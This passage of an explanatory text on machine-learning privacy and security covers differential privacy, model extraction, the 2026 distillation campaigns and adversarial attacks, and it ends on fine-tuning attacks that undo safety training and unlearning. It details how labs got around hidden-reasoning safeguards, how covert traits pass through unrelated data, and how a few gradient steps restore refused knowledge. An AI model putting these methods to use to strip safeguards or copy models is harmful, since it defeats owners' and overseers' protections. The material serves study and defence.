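3. *Clip* each gradient: if it is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise to every weight's total. The noise is normal with standard deviation σC, where σ is the *noise multiplier*.
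5. Divide by the expected batch size and take the step.
6. After the last step, calculate the total ε for a chosen δ from σ, the probability in step 1 and the number of steps.

In the two-weight model, record A's gradient was (−2, −2), which has length 2.83. Clipping with C = 1 scales the gradient down to (−0.71, −0.71). The rare word's weight now receives noise at every step, even those where no message contains the word, so its final value no longer proves that A was in the training data.

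Clipping alone gives no guarantee, and Noor and colleagues' experiment shows how unreliable it can be. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, clipping alone, and DP-SGD with ε = 5. The table gives the share of email addresses and phone numbers they extracted from three of the four models.

| Model | Copies in the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping alone | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% | 0% |
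| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 50 | 45.8% | about 45% | 0% |

With DP-SGD, none of the 9,600 tests across all four models succeeded. The privacy guarantee doesn't fully explain this, because it protects only one training example. For a detail that occurs in k examples, the effective ε is k times as large, so with 50 copies it would be 250, which is too large to rule anything out. Part of the protection may come from the noisy models learning less of everything. On a three-choice test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, and VaultGemma's fell from 54% to 32%, which is no better than guessing.

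The hospital should decide what counts as one record before it chooses ε. If it protects single letters with ε = 2, a patient with 16 letters has an effective ε of 32. To protect each patient as a whole, it would have to clip and add noise per patient, which requires more noise for the same ε.

### VaultGemma

Google has pretrained a language model of 1 billion parameters with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and the team sampled some documents up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate unit. For a passage that occurs in seven sequences, the effective ε is 14.

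The batches had to be very large, at about 518,000 sequences each, and training ran for 100,000 steps. A single sequence could contribute a gradient of length at most C, while the noise, spread over a billion weights, had a total length of roughly 19,000C. Only patterns shared by a great many sequences can stand out against that noise. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, states that the added noise is much greater than the natural randomness from sampling the data, which is further reason not to rely on sampling randomness.

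The team prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never continued with the next 50, even approximately. All the earlier Gemma models had memorised some passages. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence. The guarantee is a little weaker, because it allows the model to produce such a fact up to 7.4 times as often as a model that never saw the sequence.

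Differentially private training lowers quality considerably. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, while Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.8%. Gemma 3 has a newer training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. Google considers VaultGemma's overall performance similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. No successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

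For discharge letters, the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles that were too recent for its pretraining data. They had it write articles on AI topics and checked the claims. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct. The share fell to 33.8% with ε = 16 and to 31.6% with ε = 8, slightly below the 32.9% of the model before fine-tuning. The private models made things up in place of what they had failed to learn, rather than leaving it out. The noise seems to spread probability over more of the possible next words, including wrong ones.

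A differentially private base model doesn't protect the data that a buyer adds through fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma leaked nearly half of the details that occurred 50 times in the added data (see the table above).

### Auditing the guarantee

The proof behind DP-SGD applies to the algorithm on paper, and the program may not match it. An audit tests the program by attacking it. The auditor trains many models with a chosen record and many without it, runs a membership attack on all of them, and measures the TPR and FPR. Rearranging the inequality gives a minimum for the true ε:

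ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the developer claims ε = 2 and the attack reaches a TPR of 20% at an FPR of 1%, the true ε is at least 3.0 and the claim is false. The auditor has to allow for chance in both rates, so strong conclusions require training many models. If 300 models trained without the record produce no false positives, the auditor can be 95% sure only that the FPR is below 1%. Even if the attack detected the record every time it was present, the auditor could then show only that ε is at least about 4.6. Steinke and colleagues showed in 2023 how to audit with a single training run, by flipping a coin for each of many records to decide whether to include it in the training data.

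An audit can prove that a training program is faulty but not that it is correct, since a stronger attack or a more unusual record might have exposed a fault that the audit missed. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited an open-source training program and found, with more than 99.99% confidence, that it did not meet its claimed privacy guarantee.

Such errors are easy to make. If a program clips the average gradient of a batch of 64 instead of each record's gradient, but adds noise as if it had clipped each one, a single record can move the weights at least 64 times as far as the noise was meant to hide. Programs also commonly shuffle the data into fixed batches but calculate ε with a formula for independently sampled ones. The VaultGemma team also began with uniform batches, then changed its data loading to match the theory.

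The attack can also be flawed. Marek and colleagues report AUCs as high as 0.80 at ε = 0.1, although a correct implementation limits the AUC to about 0.53. Either the training code didn't provide the stated ε, or the members and non-members differed in some way unrelated to training. Until the cause is known, these figures are not evidence that differentially private training leaks more than the proven bound.

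### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

In all the measurements so far, the attacker left the rest of the training data unchanged. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri et al., 2022) showed that an attacker who can add training examples can make other people's records easier to detect. To attack a classifier, the attacker adds copies of the target record with a wrong label. A model trained on these copies without the genuine record has a very high loss on the correct label. Including the genuine record lowers that loss. This moves the IN and OUT distributions further apart, so LiRA can separate them more easily. Poisoning less than 0.1% of the data improved inference attacks by a factor of 10 to 100. Poisoning also improved the extraction of text from language models.

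An attacker can also extract training data by supplying the base model. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered pretrained weights so that fine-tuning would store individual training examples in them, which the attacker could later recover. They did not change the fine-tuning data or the training code.

Differential privacy covers both attacks, because its definition holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one, and DP-SGD's proof makes no assumption about the initial weights. Poisoning can raise the leakage only up to the bound. At ε = 2, the bound limits the attacker's true positive rate to 7.4% at a 1% false positive rate. At ε = 8, it allows almost any attack, and Feng and Tramèr came close to the theoretical limit on privately fine-tuned models whose base weights they had altered. If the hospital lets many clerks add letters, or downloads its base model from a stranger,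 it can't rely on the modest success rates that researchers measured on untampered data and weights. It would need an ε small enough to make the bound acceptable, and would have to check whether the drafts are still good enough to use.

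## Copying a model through its outputs

The attackers in the last two sections wanted to learn about a model's training data, but others want the model itself. If the hospital's drafting model works well, a software firm might want its own without collecting letters or paying doctors to check drafts. If the firm gets a login to the hospital's service, it can attempt model extraction by sending prompts and reading the drafts it gets back.

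### Three kinds of copy

The firm could aim for any of three results:

- *Exact recovery* means working out all the weights, or other weights that give the same output for every input.
- *Partial recovery* means working out some of the weights, or a fact about the architecture such as the width of a layer.
- *Distillation* means training another model on the outputs. The new model behaves like the original on many inputs, but its weights are different.

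It is easy to believe that a chat window protects against all three:

1. The weights stay on the server, and customers receive only outputs.
2. The value of the model lies in its weights.
3. Outputs reveal too little about the weights to help a copier.
4. So nobody can copy the model through its interface.

The first premise fails if somebody steals the weights file, which is a separate threat. Whether the second and third premises hold depends on the kind of copy.

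### Exact recovery of small networks

In the two-weight model, a message with only the common word scores w₁ and one with only the rare word scores w₂, so two queries are enough to copy the whole model.

Neural networks are harder to copy because their neurons switch on and off. A common type of neuron, the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Take a network with one input x and one such neuron, whose output is a·max(0, wx + b). Its graph is flat on one side of the point x = −b/w and has a constant slope of aw on the other. An attacker who queries closely spaced inputs can find the bend and measure the slope. These measurements don't determine a, w and b separately, because doubling w and b while halving a leaves every output the same. The attacker can therefore reproduce the network's outputs without knowing the original values.

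Every neuron in every layer of a deep network produces bends, and the attacker has to work out which neuron produced each one. The best attack of 2020 needed a manageable number of queries, but its computing time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an attack whose computing time grows only polynomially. It can recover all the parameters to any precision the attacker chooses, and the paper applies it to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

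That attack needs the network's numerical outputs. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, presented the first attack that works, at least in theory, when the interface returns only a label such as "cat". It takes several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. A later paper claimed that polynomial time is enough in this setting too, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that this isn't always true. A single neuron that is almost always switched on can block the attack, and finding an input that switches it off gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They also propose a workaround. Two more papers on these attacks appeared in September 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign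 Recovery* and, for attackers who don't know the architecture, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*.

The third premise is false for small ReLU networks. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why this result doesn't carry over to commercial language models. A language model takes tokens as input, so an attacker can't shift a word by a thousandth to look for a bend. It often uses neurons other than ReLU, and it has components, such as attention, that the attacks can't handle. Its interface rounds the outputs. It is also far larger. Even the 600-million-parameter models in the poisoning experiments had about 500 times as many weights as the image classifier.

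### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues therefore tried to recover only the last layer. Just before a language model chooses a token, it reduces the whole prompt to a list of h numbers, the *hidden vector*. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, which has one row of h numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score (or *logit*) per token, which the model turns into a probability. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, 32,000 scores come from 4,096 numbers.

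Here is the same arrangement with five tokens and h = 2. The three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). An attacker sees only the last three columns.

| Token | Row of W | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | −5 |

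The third column is the second minus the first, although five scores could vary in five independent ways. A fourth prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because its hidden vector would be a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The table has only two independent columns, however many prompts the attacker tries. Its rank is therefore 2, so the attacker can infer that h is 2.

The first two columns also reveal most of W. Their rows are (1, 3) for A, (2, 1) for B, (3, 4) for C, (0, 5) for D and (5, 0) for E. These are the true rows multiplied by the matrix G, whose rows are (1, 3) and (2, 1). The multiplication preserves the relations between tokens, so C is still A + B and D is still 2A − B. The attacker lacks only the four numbers in G, or h² numbers in general. The attacker can't work these out from the scores, because a model with the altered last layer and correspondingly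 altered hidden vectors would give exactly the same scores.

In real models, the extra columns never cancel exactly because of rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues measured how much the columns vary in each independent direction and looked for the sharpest drop. Their estimate was within one of the published dimension for five of six open models. The exception was the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions but turned out to use only 757.

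Commercial interfaces did not return the scores of every token. But OpenAI's interface reported probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose, which together allowed the remaining scores to be reconstructed. With OpenAI's permission, researchers attacked five of its models. They recovered the last layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the hidden dimension, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would have cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

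All the other layers stayed hidden. The largest LLaMA model of that generation has 65 billion parameters, and its last layer holds about 262 million of them, or 0.4%. The researchers saw no obvious way to recover the layer before it and no immediate practical use for what they had found. The third premise is therefore slightly wrong for language models, though a competitor who learned 0.4% of the weights would be no closer to running the model.

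### Distillation

A copier who wants a working model doesn't need the original weights. The copier can train a *student* model on text from the original, the *teacher*, with the ordinary training rule. Suppose that the teacher gives token i the probability qᵢ and the student gives it pᵢ. If the student can see the teacher's probabilities, its loss is

L = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ

and the derivative of L with respect to the student's score for token i is pᵢ − qᵢ. A gradient step therefore raises the score of every token to which the student gives too little probability and lowers the others. With three tokens, a teacher at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a student at one third each, the derivatives are about (−0.37, 0.13, 0.23).

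In a chat window, the student's owner sees only the token that the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote the first of the three tokens, the derivatives are (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33), as if the teacher had given that token a probability of 1. But the teacher writes the first token 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%, so averaging the derivatives over many answers gives (−0.37, 0.13, 0.23) again. Hiding the probabilities makes distillation noisier, so the copier needs more answers, but those answers still contain information about the probabilities.

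Distillation is a standard method that today mostly means training a model on data written by a stronger one. Google, for example, makes its small Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, as Toner (2026) noted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner, who directs a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained that a developer can't use distillation to steal a model wholesale, but can use it to speed up or skip some stages of building one. The developer still needs a pretrained model, computing power and engineers.

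The argument about interfaces fails for distillation because its second premise is false there. A copier can get much of a model's value without learning anything about its weights. The software firm wants good discharge letters, and the hospital's model produces them for anyone who can log in.

### The campaigns of 2026

Three American developers reported in February 2026 that others were distilling their models without permission. Anthropic has published the most figures, and the table lists its claims about its Claude models. In the table, an exchange is one request and its answer.

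| Lab accused | Exchanges | Period | Date of claim (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | February |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not given | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | February |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | June |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | September |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | September |
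| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | September |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | September |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which counts about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The June figure comes from a letter to two US senators, which Music Business Worldwide reported in *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The rest come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which also accuses SenseTime and MiniMax but gives no counts for them. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures should not be added together.

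An exchange in the table isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed them the answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of these for training. In most of Zhipu's exchanges, Claude cleaned up text Zhipu had already collected. In February, Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had used Claude as a reward model to grade answers.

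OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a letter of 12 February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways to disguise this, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter on Chinese firms that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and a form of preference training. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the same kind of attack on Google's Gemini models. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google counted more than 100,000 prompts meant to expose and replicate Gemini's reasoning, and said that its systems had countered them automatically.

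These are all the companies' own claims. Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It has published totals and descriptions but not the logs, so outsiders can't check the counts. On 8 September, US agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad). The agencies' accusation partly supports the companies' claims, although the American government isn't a neutral party.

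The accused companies have said little. None of the three labs named in February had responded when TechInformed published its report. In June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). They quote Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who pointed out that distillation is common across the industry and called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China's government rejects the claims and has threatened countermeasures.

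It is unclear how much the copying helped. In February, Anthropic wrote that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Toner told the Senate that there is strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She said public information did not show how much it contributes, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the September disclosures do not measure this either. Anthropic reports that in its own tests, distillation gave large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but does not give the results. A useful test would train two copies of the same student model, one on the collected answers and one on an equal amount of other good data.

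### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can pick up more than its owner intended. Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning* in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on the lists, which never mentioned cats. Asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" This worked reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. (Clean examples can strengthen such a trait, as the number lists for Michael showed.)

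Traits pass on in this way when teacher and student start from the same weights, and an argument about a single gradient step shows why the start matters. Let both begin at the same weights, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

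ηJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. So whatever the input is about, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. If Δ was a gradient step that lowered the loss for some trait, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

In the two-weight model, let the teacher and the student start at (0, 0). The teacher trains on record A and moves to (1, 1), so it scores A at 2. Without training on A, the student trains on the teacher's answer to a message with only the common word, which is 1. With η at 0.5, the student moves to (0.5, 0), and its score for A rises from 0 to 0.5. A second student starts at (2, −2), where it also scores A at 0. Training on the same message and answer moves it to (1.5, −2), and its score for A falls to −0.5, further from the teacher's score.

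The argument covers one small training step, but training takes thousands of steps, and J changes along the way. It also gives no minimum size for the effect, which can be zero, as when a message contains neither word. Finally, the argument assumes that the teacher's trait comes from a change in its weights, but the teacher in the cat experiment had only an instruction in its prompt.

The effect may also depend on how the student trains. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to this method. The experiments with Michael also used added weights in nearly every run. If that explanation is right, the risk is lower when a developer trains all of a student's weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so results on its models can't easily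 confirm or rule out the explanation.

If a rival distils Claude into a model with a different starting point, that model should therefore inherit few traits by this route. The risk is greater for a developer that distils one version of its own model into another, or for a hospital that fine-tunes one copy of a model on text from another. Reading the text would not reveal the problem, because the text doesn't mention the trait.

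### Restricting what the interface returns

Restricting access to scores works fairly well against partial recovery. Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. If customers cannot see probabilities but can still adjust scores, an attacker can recover the scores by watching which token the model outputs. The best attack of this kind needed 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times the 0.25 needed when probabilities were visible, which a wealthy attacker might accept. All the attacks in the paper needed the option to adjust scores, so removing it stops them, although the researchers warn that other settings could leak the same information.

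The owner can also mislead the attacker. Carlini and colleagues added random extra dimensions to the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, which made the model look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768.

None of this hinders distillation much, since the copier needs only text. The most valuable text is often the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which Anthropic replaces with a summary. Anthropic reports that one lab that knew about this sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different method of getting at the full reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. As with backdoors, a control that stops nearly every attempt can still fail when the attacker can make thousands. Anthropic has since made the reasoning harder to reach in Claude Fable 5.1, but no test of that change against a determined attacker is public.

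### Rate limits and account detection

A rate limit caps how many requests one account can send. Anthropic's figures suggest that a limit would have done little to stop these copying campaigns. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. A limit low enough to stop that would also have stopped most paying customers. Xiaomi's campaign averaged about 13 requests per account per day. Alibaba's accounts averaged up to 860 each on its busiest day, but a programmer using an automated coding assistant might also send hundreds.

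Detection therefore has to link accounts. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and large numbers of similar prompts. It can also require users to prove their identity. When it finds a campaign, it bans the accounts, but it reports that new ones quickly replace them. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group.

The number of exchanges rose steeply between February and September. This could mean that the controls are failing or that Anthropic has become better at detecting copying. A company also can't count the campaigns it misses, so its reports can't show what share of copying it catches.

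In one case a control did seem to deter a copier, though only from copying one model. Zhipu tried to collect Claude Fable's answers on computer security and gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, it then switched to an older Claude model and to a rival company's best model because it considered their safeguards weaker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information on these attempts, which might help when a copier moves from one company's model to another's.

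Account controls can't stop copiers who have no account. Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude bought from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that real customers had used. Toner adds that stricter controls are likely to flag legitimate customers too.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A *watermark* is a pattern that the owner puts into a model's text, for example by slightly favouring tokens from a secret list. Suppose that half of all tokens are on the list and the watermark raises their share from 50% to 55%. A text of 1,000 tokens would then contain about 550 listed tokens instead of about 500. Chance alone would produce an excess that large in about one text in 1,300. A student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, so it should pick up some of this preference. If it picks up only a fifth, raising the share to 51%, the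 owner would need 25,000 tokens for equally strong evidence, and could collect them from a public chatbot in an afternoon.

A watermark can't prevent distillation, since it can be detected only after the copy exists. It may not prove who distilled the model either, because people post chatbot answers all over the web and a student model could pick up a faint watermark from an ordinary crawl. The cleaning and rewriting that OpenAI describes could also remove much of the watermark.

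A *fingerprint* is a behaviour, such as an odd answer to a secret question, that owners plant in a model so that they can recognise it later. It is a backdoor with a harmless purpose, so clean fine-tuning may weaken it without removing it. If owners can ask the question as many times as they like, an answer that no other model would give is good evidence even if it appears only 7% of the time. Fingerprints should therefore work reasonably well against somebody who has copied the weights, but they work badly against distillation, because the student model never trains on the odd answer if the copier never asks the secret question.

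Membership inference offers a third kind of proof. The owner could write two answers to some requests, send one at random and keep the other. If a suspected model's weights are public, as those of many Chinese models are, the owner can check whether the model assigns higher probability to the sent answers than to the kept ones. The OLMo 2 experiment suggests that a small number of pairs could be enough. A lab that rewrote the answers before training on them would be harder to catch.

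The hospital can rely on simpler controls because it knows every doctor who has an account. A login that requested drafts for thousands of invented patients would stand out more than it would among a public service's customers. The hospital has more reason to worry if it rents its model from an intermediary. Anthropic says the conversations that labs collected or forwarded included names, email addresses and company data from people who did not know where their text was going. A reseller that stores the hospital's drafts could sell patients' details along with the outputs needed to copy the model.

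## What an attacker gains from the weights

An attacker with the weights file does not need distillation, because they have the original model and can run it without the owner's filters, logs or limits. If a contractor copied the hospital's drafting model, the hospital would need to know what the contractor could do that a doctor with a login could not.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What the attacker gets | What it adds |
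|---|---|---|
| Text only | The model's answers | Trying prompts and reading the results |
| Output scores | Also the probabilities of possible tokens | Seeing whether a change to the prompt made the wanted answer more likely, even if the answer stayed the same |
| Gradients | Also how fast the loss changes with each number in the input | Calculating which changes to the input will help most |
| Full weights | The whole model | All of the above without limits or logs, and the ability to train further |

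An attacker who sees only scores can estimate a gradient by changing one input number at a time. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, so one estimate takes about 150,000 queries. An attacker with the weights can calculate the same gradient in a single pass back through the network.

Fine-tuning services are hard to place in this order because their customers can train a model but can't read its weights. The provider can also inspect the training data and limit the number of training steps.

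An attacker can do the same things with a weights file whether the owner published it or somebody stole it. But anyone can download published weights, including researchers who look for faults and buyers who scan for backdoors. Stolen weights may stay with one group, and the owner may not know about the theft. A developer can also add safeguards before publishing a model, whereas a thief may get a version from before safety training.

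An attacker who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### Searching for misleading inputs

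Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the input to construct slightly altered inputs called adversarial examples.

Suppose a classifier takes three measurements from a patient, each on a standard scale, and calculates

s = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃

The model answers "urgent" if s is above 0. For a patient with measurements (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), s is 0.9. The gradient of s with respect to the input is (2, −1, 1), so an attacker who can change each measurement by at most 0.25 lowers s the most by reducing the first and third by 0.25 and raising the second by 0.25. The input becomes (0.05, 0.45, 0.25), s falls to −0.1, and the answer changes to "not urgent". Lowering all three measurements by 0.25 would have left s at 0.4.

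With more inputs, the change to each one can be much smaller. Suppose a classifier takes 10,000 pixels as input, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If the attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction the gradient gives, s moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the attacker picks the directions at random, the effects mostly cancel and s typically moves by about 0.01. In a deep network the gradient is accurate only near the current input, so the attacker takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one.

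Text is harder to alter this way, because a prompt consists of whole tokens. The gradient can only suggest which replacements are worth testing.

### Attacking one model with another model's gradients

Keeping the weights secret does not fully protect a model from attacks that need gradients. An attacker can use the gradient of a different model to alter an input, then send that input to the secret model. Suppose another clinic trained a classifier on other patients and got the weights (1.8, −1.1, 0.9). This classifier gives the original patient a score of 0.77 and the altered input −0.18, so the same alteration misleads both classifiers.

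*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) offers an explanation for this *transfer*. Images contain faint patterns, which the paper calls non-robust features, that help to predict the label but that a small alteration can reverse. Classifiers trained on different samples of similar data learn many of the same patterns, so an alteration that exploits a pattern in one classifier also works on others that use it.

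To test this, the researchers altered images so that a standard classifier misread them, and labelled each image with the class that the alteration was meant to produce. These labels look wrong to a person. The researchers then trained classifiers of five different designs on the altered images. The original classifier's adversarial examples most often misled the designs that reached the highest test accuracy after this training.

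Later work qualified the explanation. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features depend on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, so the two are less separate than they seem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares models trained on different kinds of learning task and finds that adversarial examples hardly transfer between them. Similar data may therefore not be enough for transfer if the training differs too much.

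For language models, these findings give reasons both to expect transfer and to doubt it. Developers pretrain on overlapping web text, which should help attacks transfer. But refusals come mostly from post-training, where each developer uses its own examples and methods. Transfer is most plausible between closely related models, such as the hospital's model and the public base model it started from, or a hosted model and a student distilled from it. The hospital could check this by searching for misleading prompts on the public base model and then trying them on its own model.

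### Why a few training steps can undo a safeguard

Someone with the weights can also continue the training. A developer who overlooks this might defend publishing a model as follows:

1. Safety training has taught the model to refuse dangerous requests.
2. Testers tried thousands of prompts and could not get past the refusals.
3. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model that the testers examined.
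4. So publishing the weights adds no danger.

The third premise stops holding once the attacker takes a gradient step. How much a few steps can change the model depends on whether it lacks the dangerous knowledge or has only been trained not to output it.

A small model with two facts makes the difference visible. Its score for question i is s·kᵢ, where kᵢ is high if the model knows the fact and s is a switch that all questions share. The correct score is always 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradients are

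∂L/∂s = (s·kᵢ − 1)·kᵢ and ∂L/∂kᵢ = (s·kᵢ − 1)·s

Model A learned both facts in pretraining, so k₁ and k₂ are 1, but safety training has reduced s to 0. Model B never saw the facts, so k₁ and k₂ are 0, while s is 1. Both models score 0 on both questions, and no prompt could distinguish them. An attacker now trains each model on question 1 alone, with a learning rate of 0.5.

| | Model A, question 1 | Model A, question 2 | Model B, question 1 | Model B, question 2 |
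|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After 2 steps | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0 |

On question 1, the two models improve at exactly the same speed. On question 2, which the attacker never trained on, model A recovers almost as fast, because training on question 1 has turned the shared switch back on. Model B doesn't improve on question 2, so to restore a whole field of knowledge in it, the attacker would need training data that cover the whole field.

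Safety training often seems to work in a similar way, though real models have no single switch of this kind. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds only a minimal "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in the model. The long passages of novels that reappeared after fine-tuning fit this description.

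### Unlearning

*Unlearning* knowledge, as opposed to a backdoor, is further training meant to leave a model as if certain material had never been in its data. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each method used 1,600 short excerpts (at most about 800,000 tokens) of the material to be removed, and up to 1,600 ordinary excerpts to preserve the model's other abilities.

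They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, four-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. Guessing scores 0.25. They then tried 11 attacks. Five searched for prompts, and six altered the weights or the model's internal activations. The table shows the best result from each kind of attack for five of the unlearning methods. The last column gives a rating from 0 to 1 for the unlearned model's ordinary conversation.

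| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best attack on the model itself | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

An attacker with the weights raised the score of a model treated with representation rerouting by 0.40. The best prompt attack raised it by only 0.02, so a tester limited to prompts would conclude that the method had removed the knowledge. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo the leading unlearning methods. Only TAR kept the score low, and the TAR model struggled to write fluent text.

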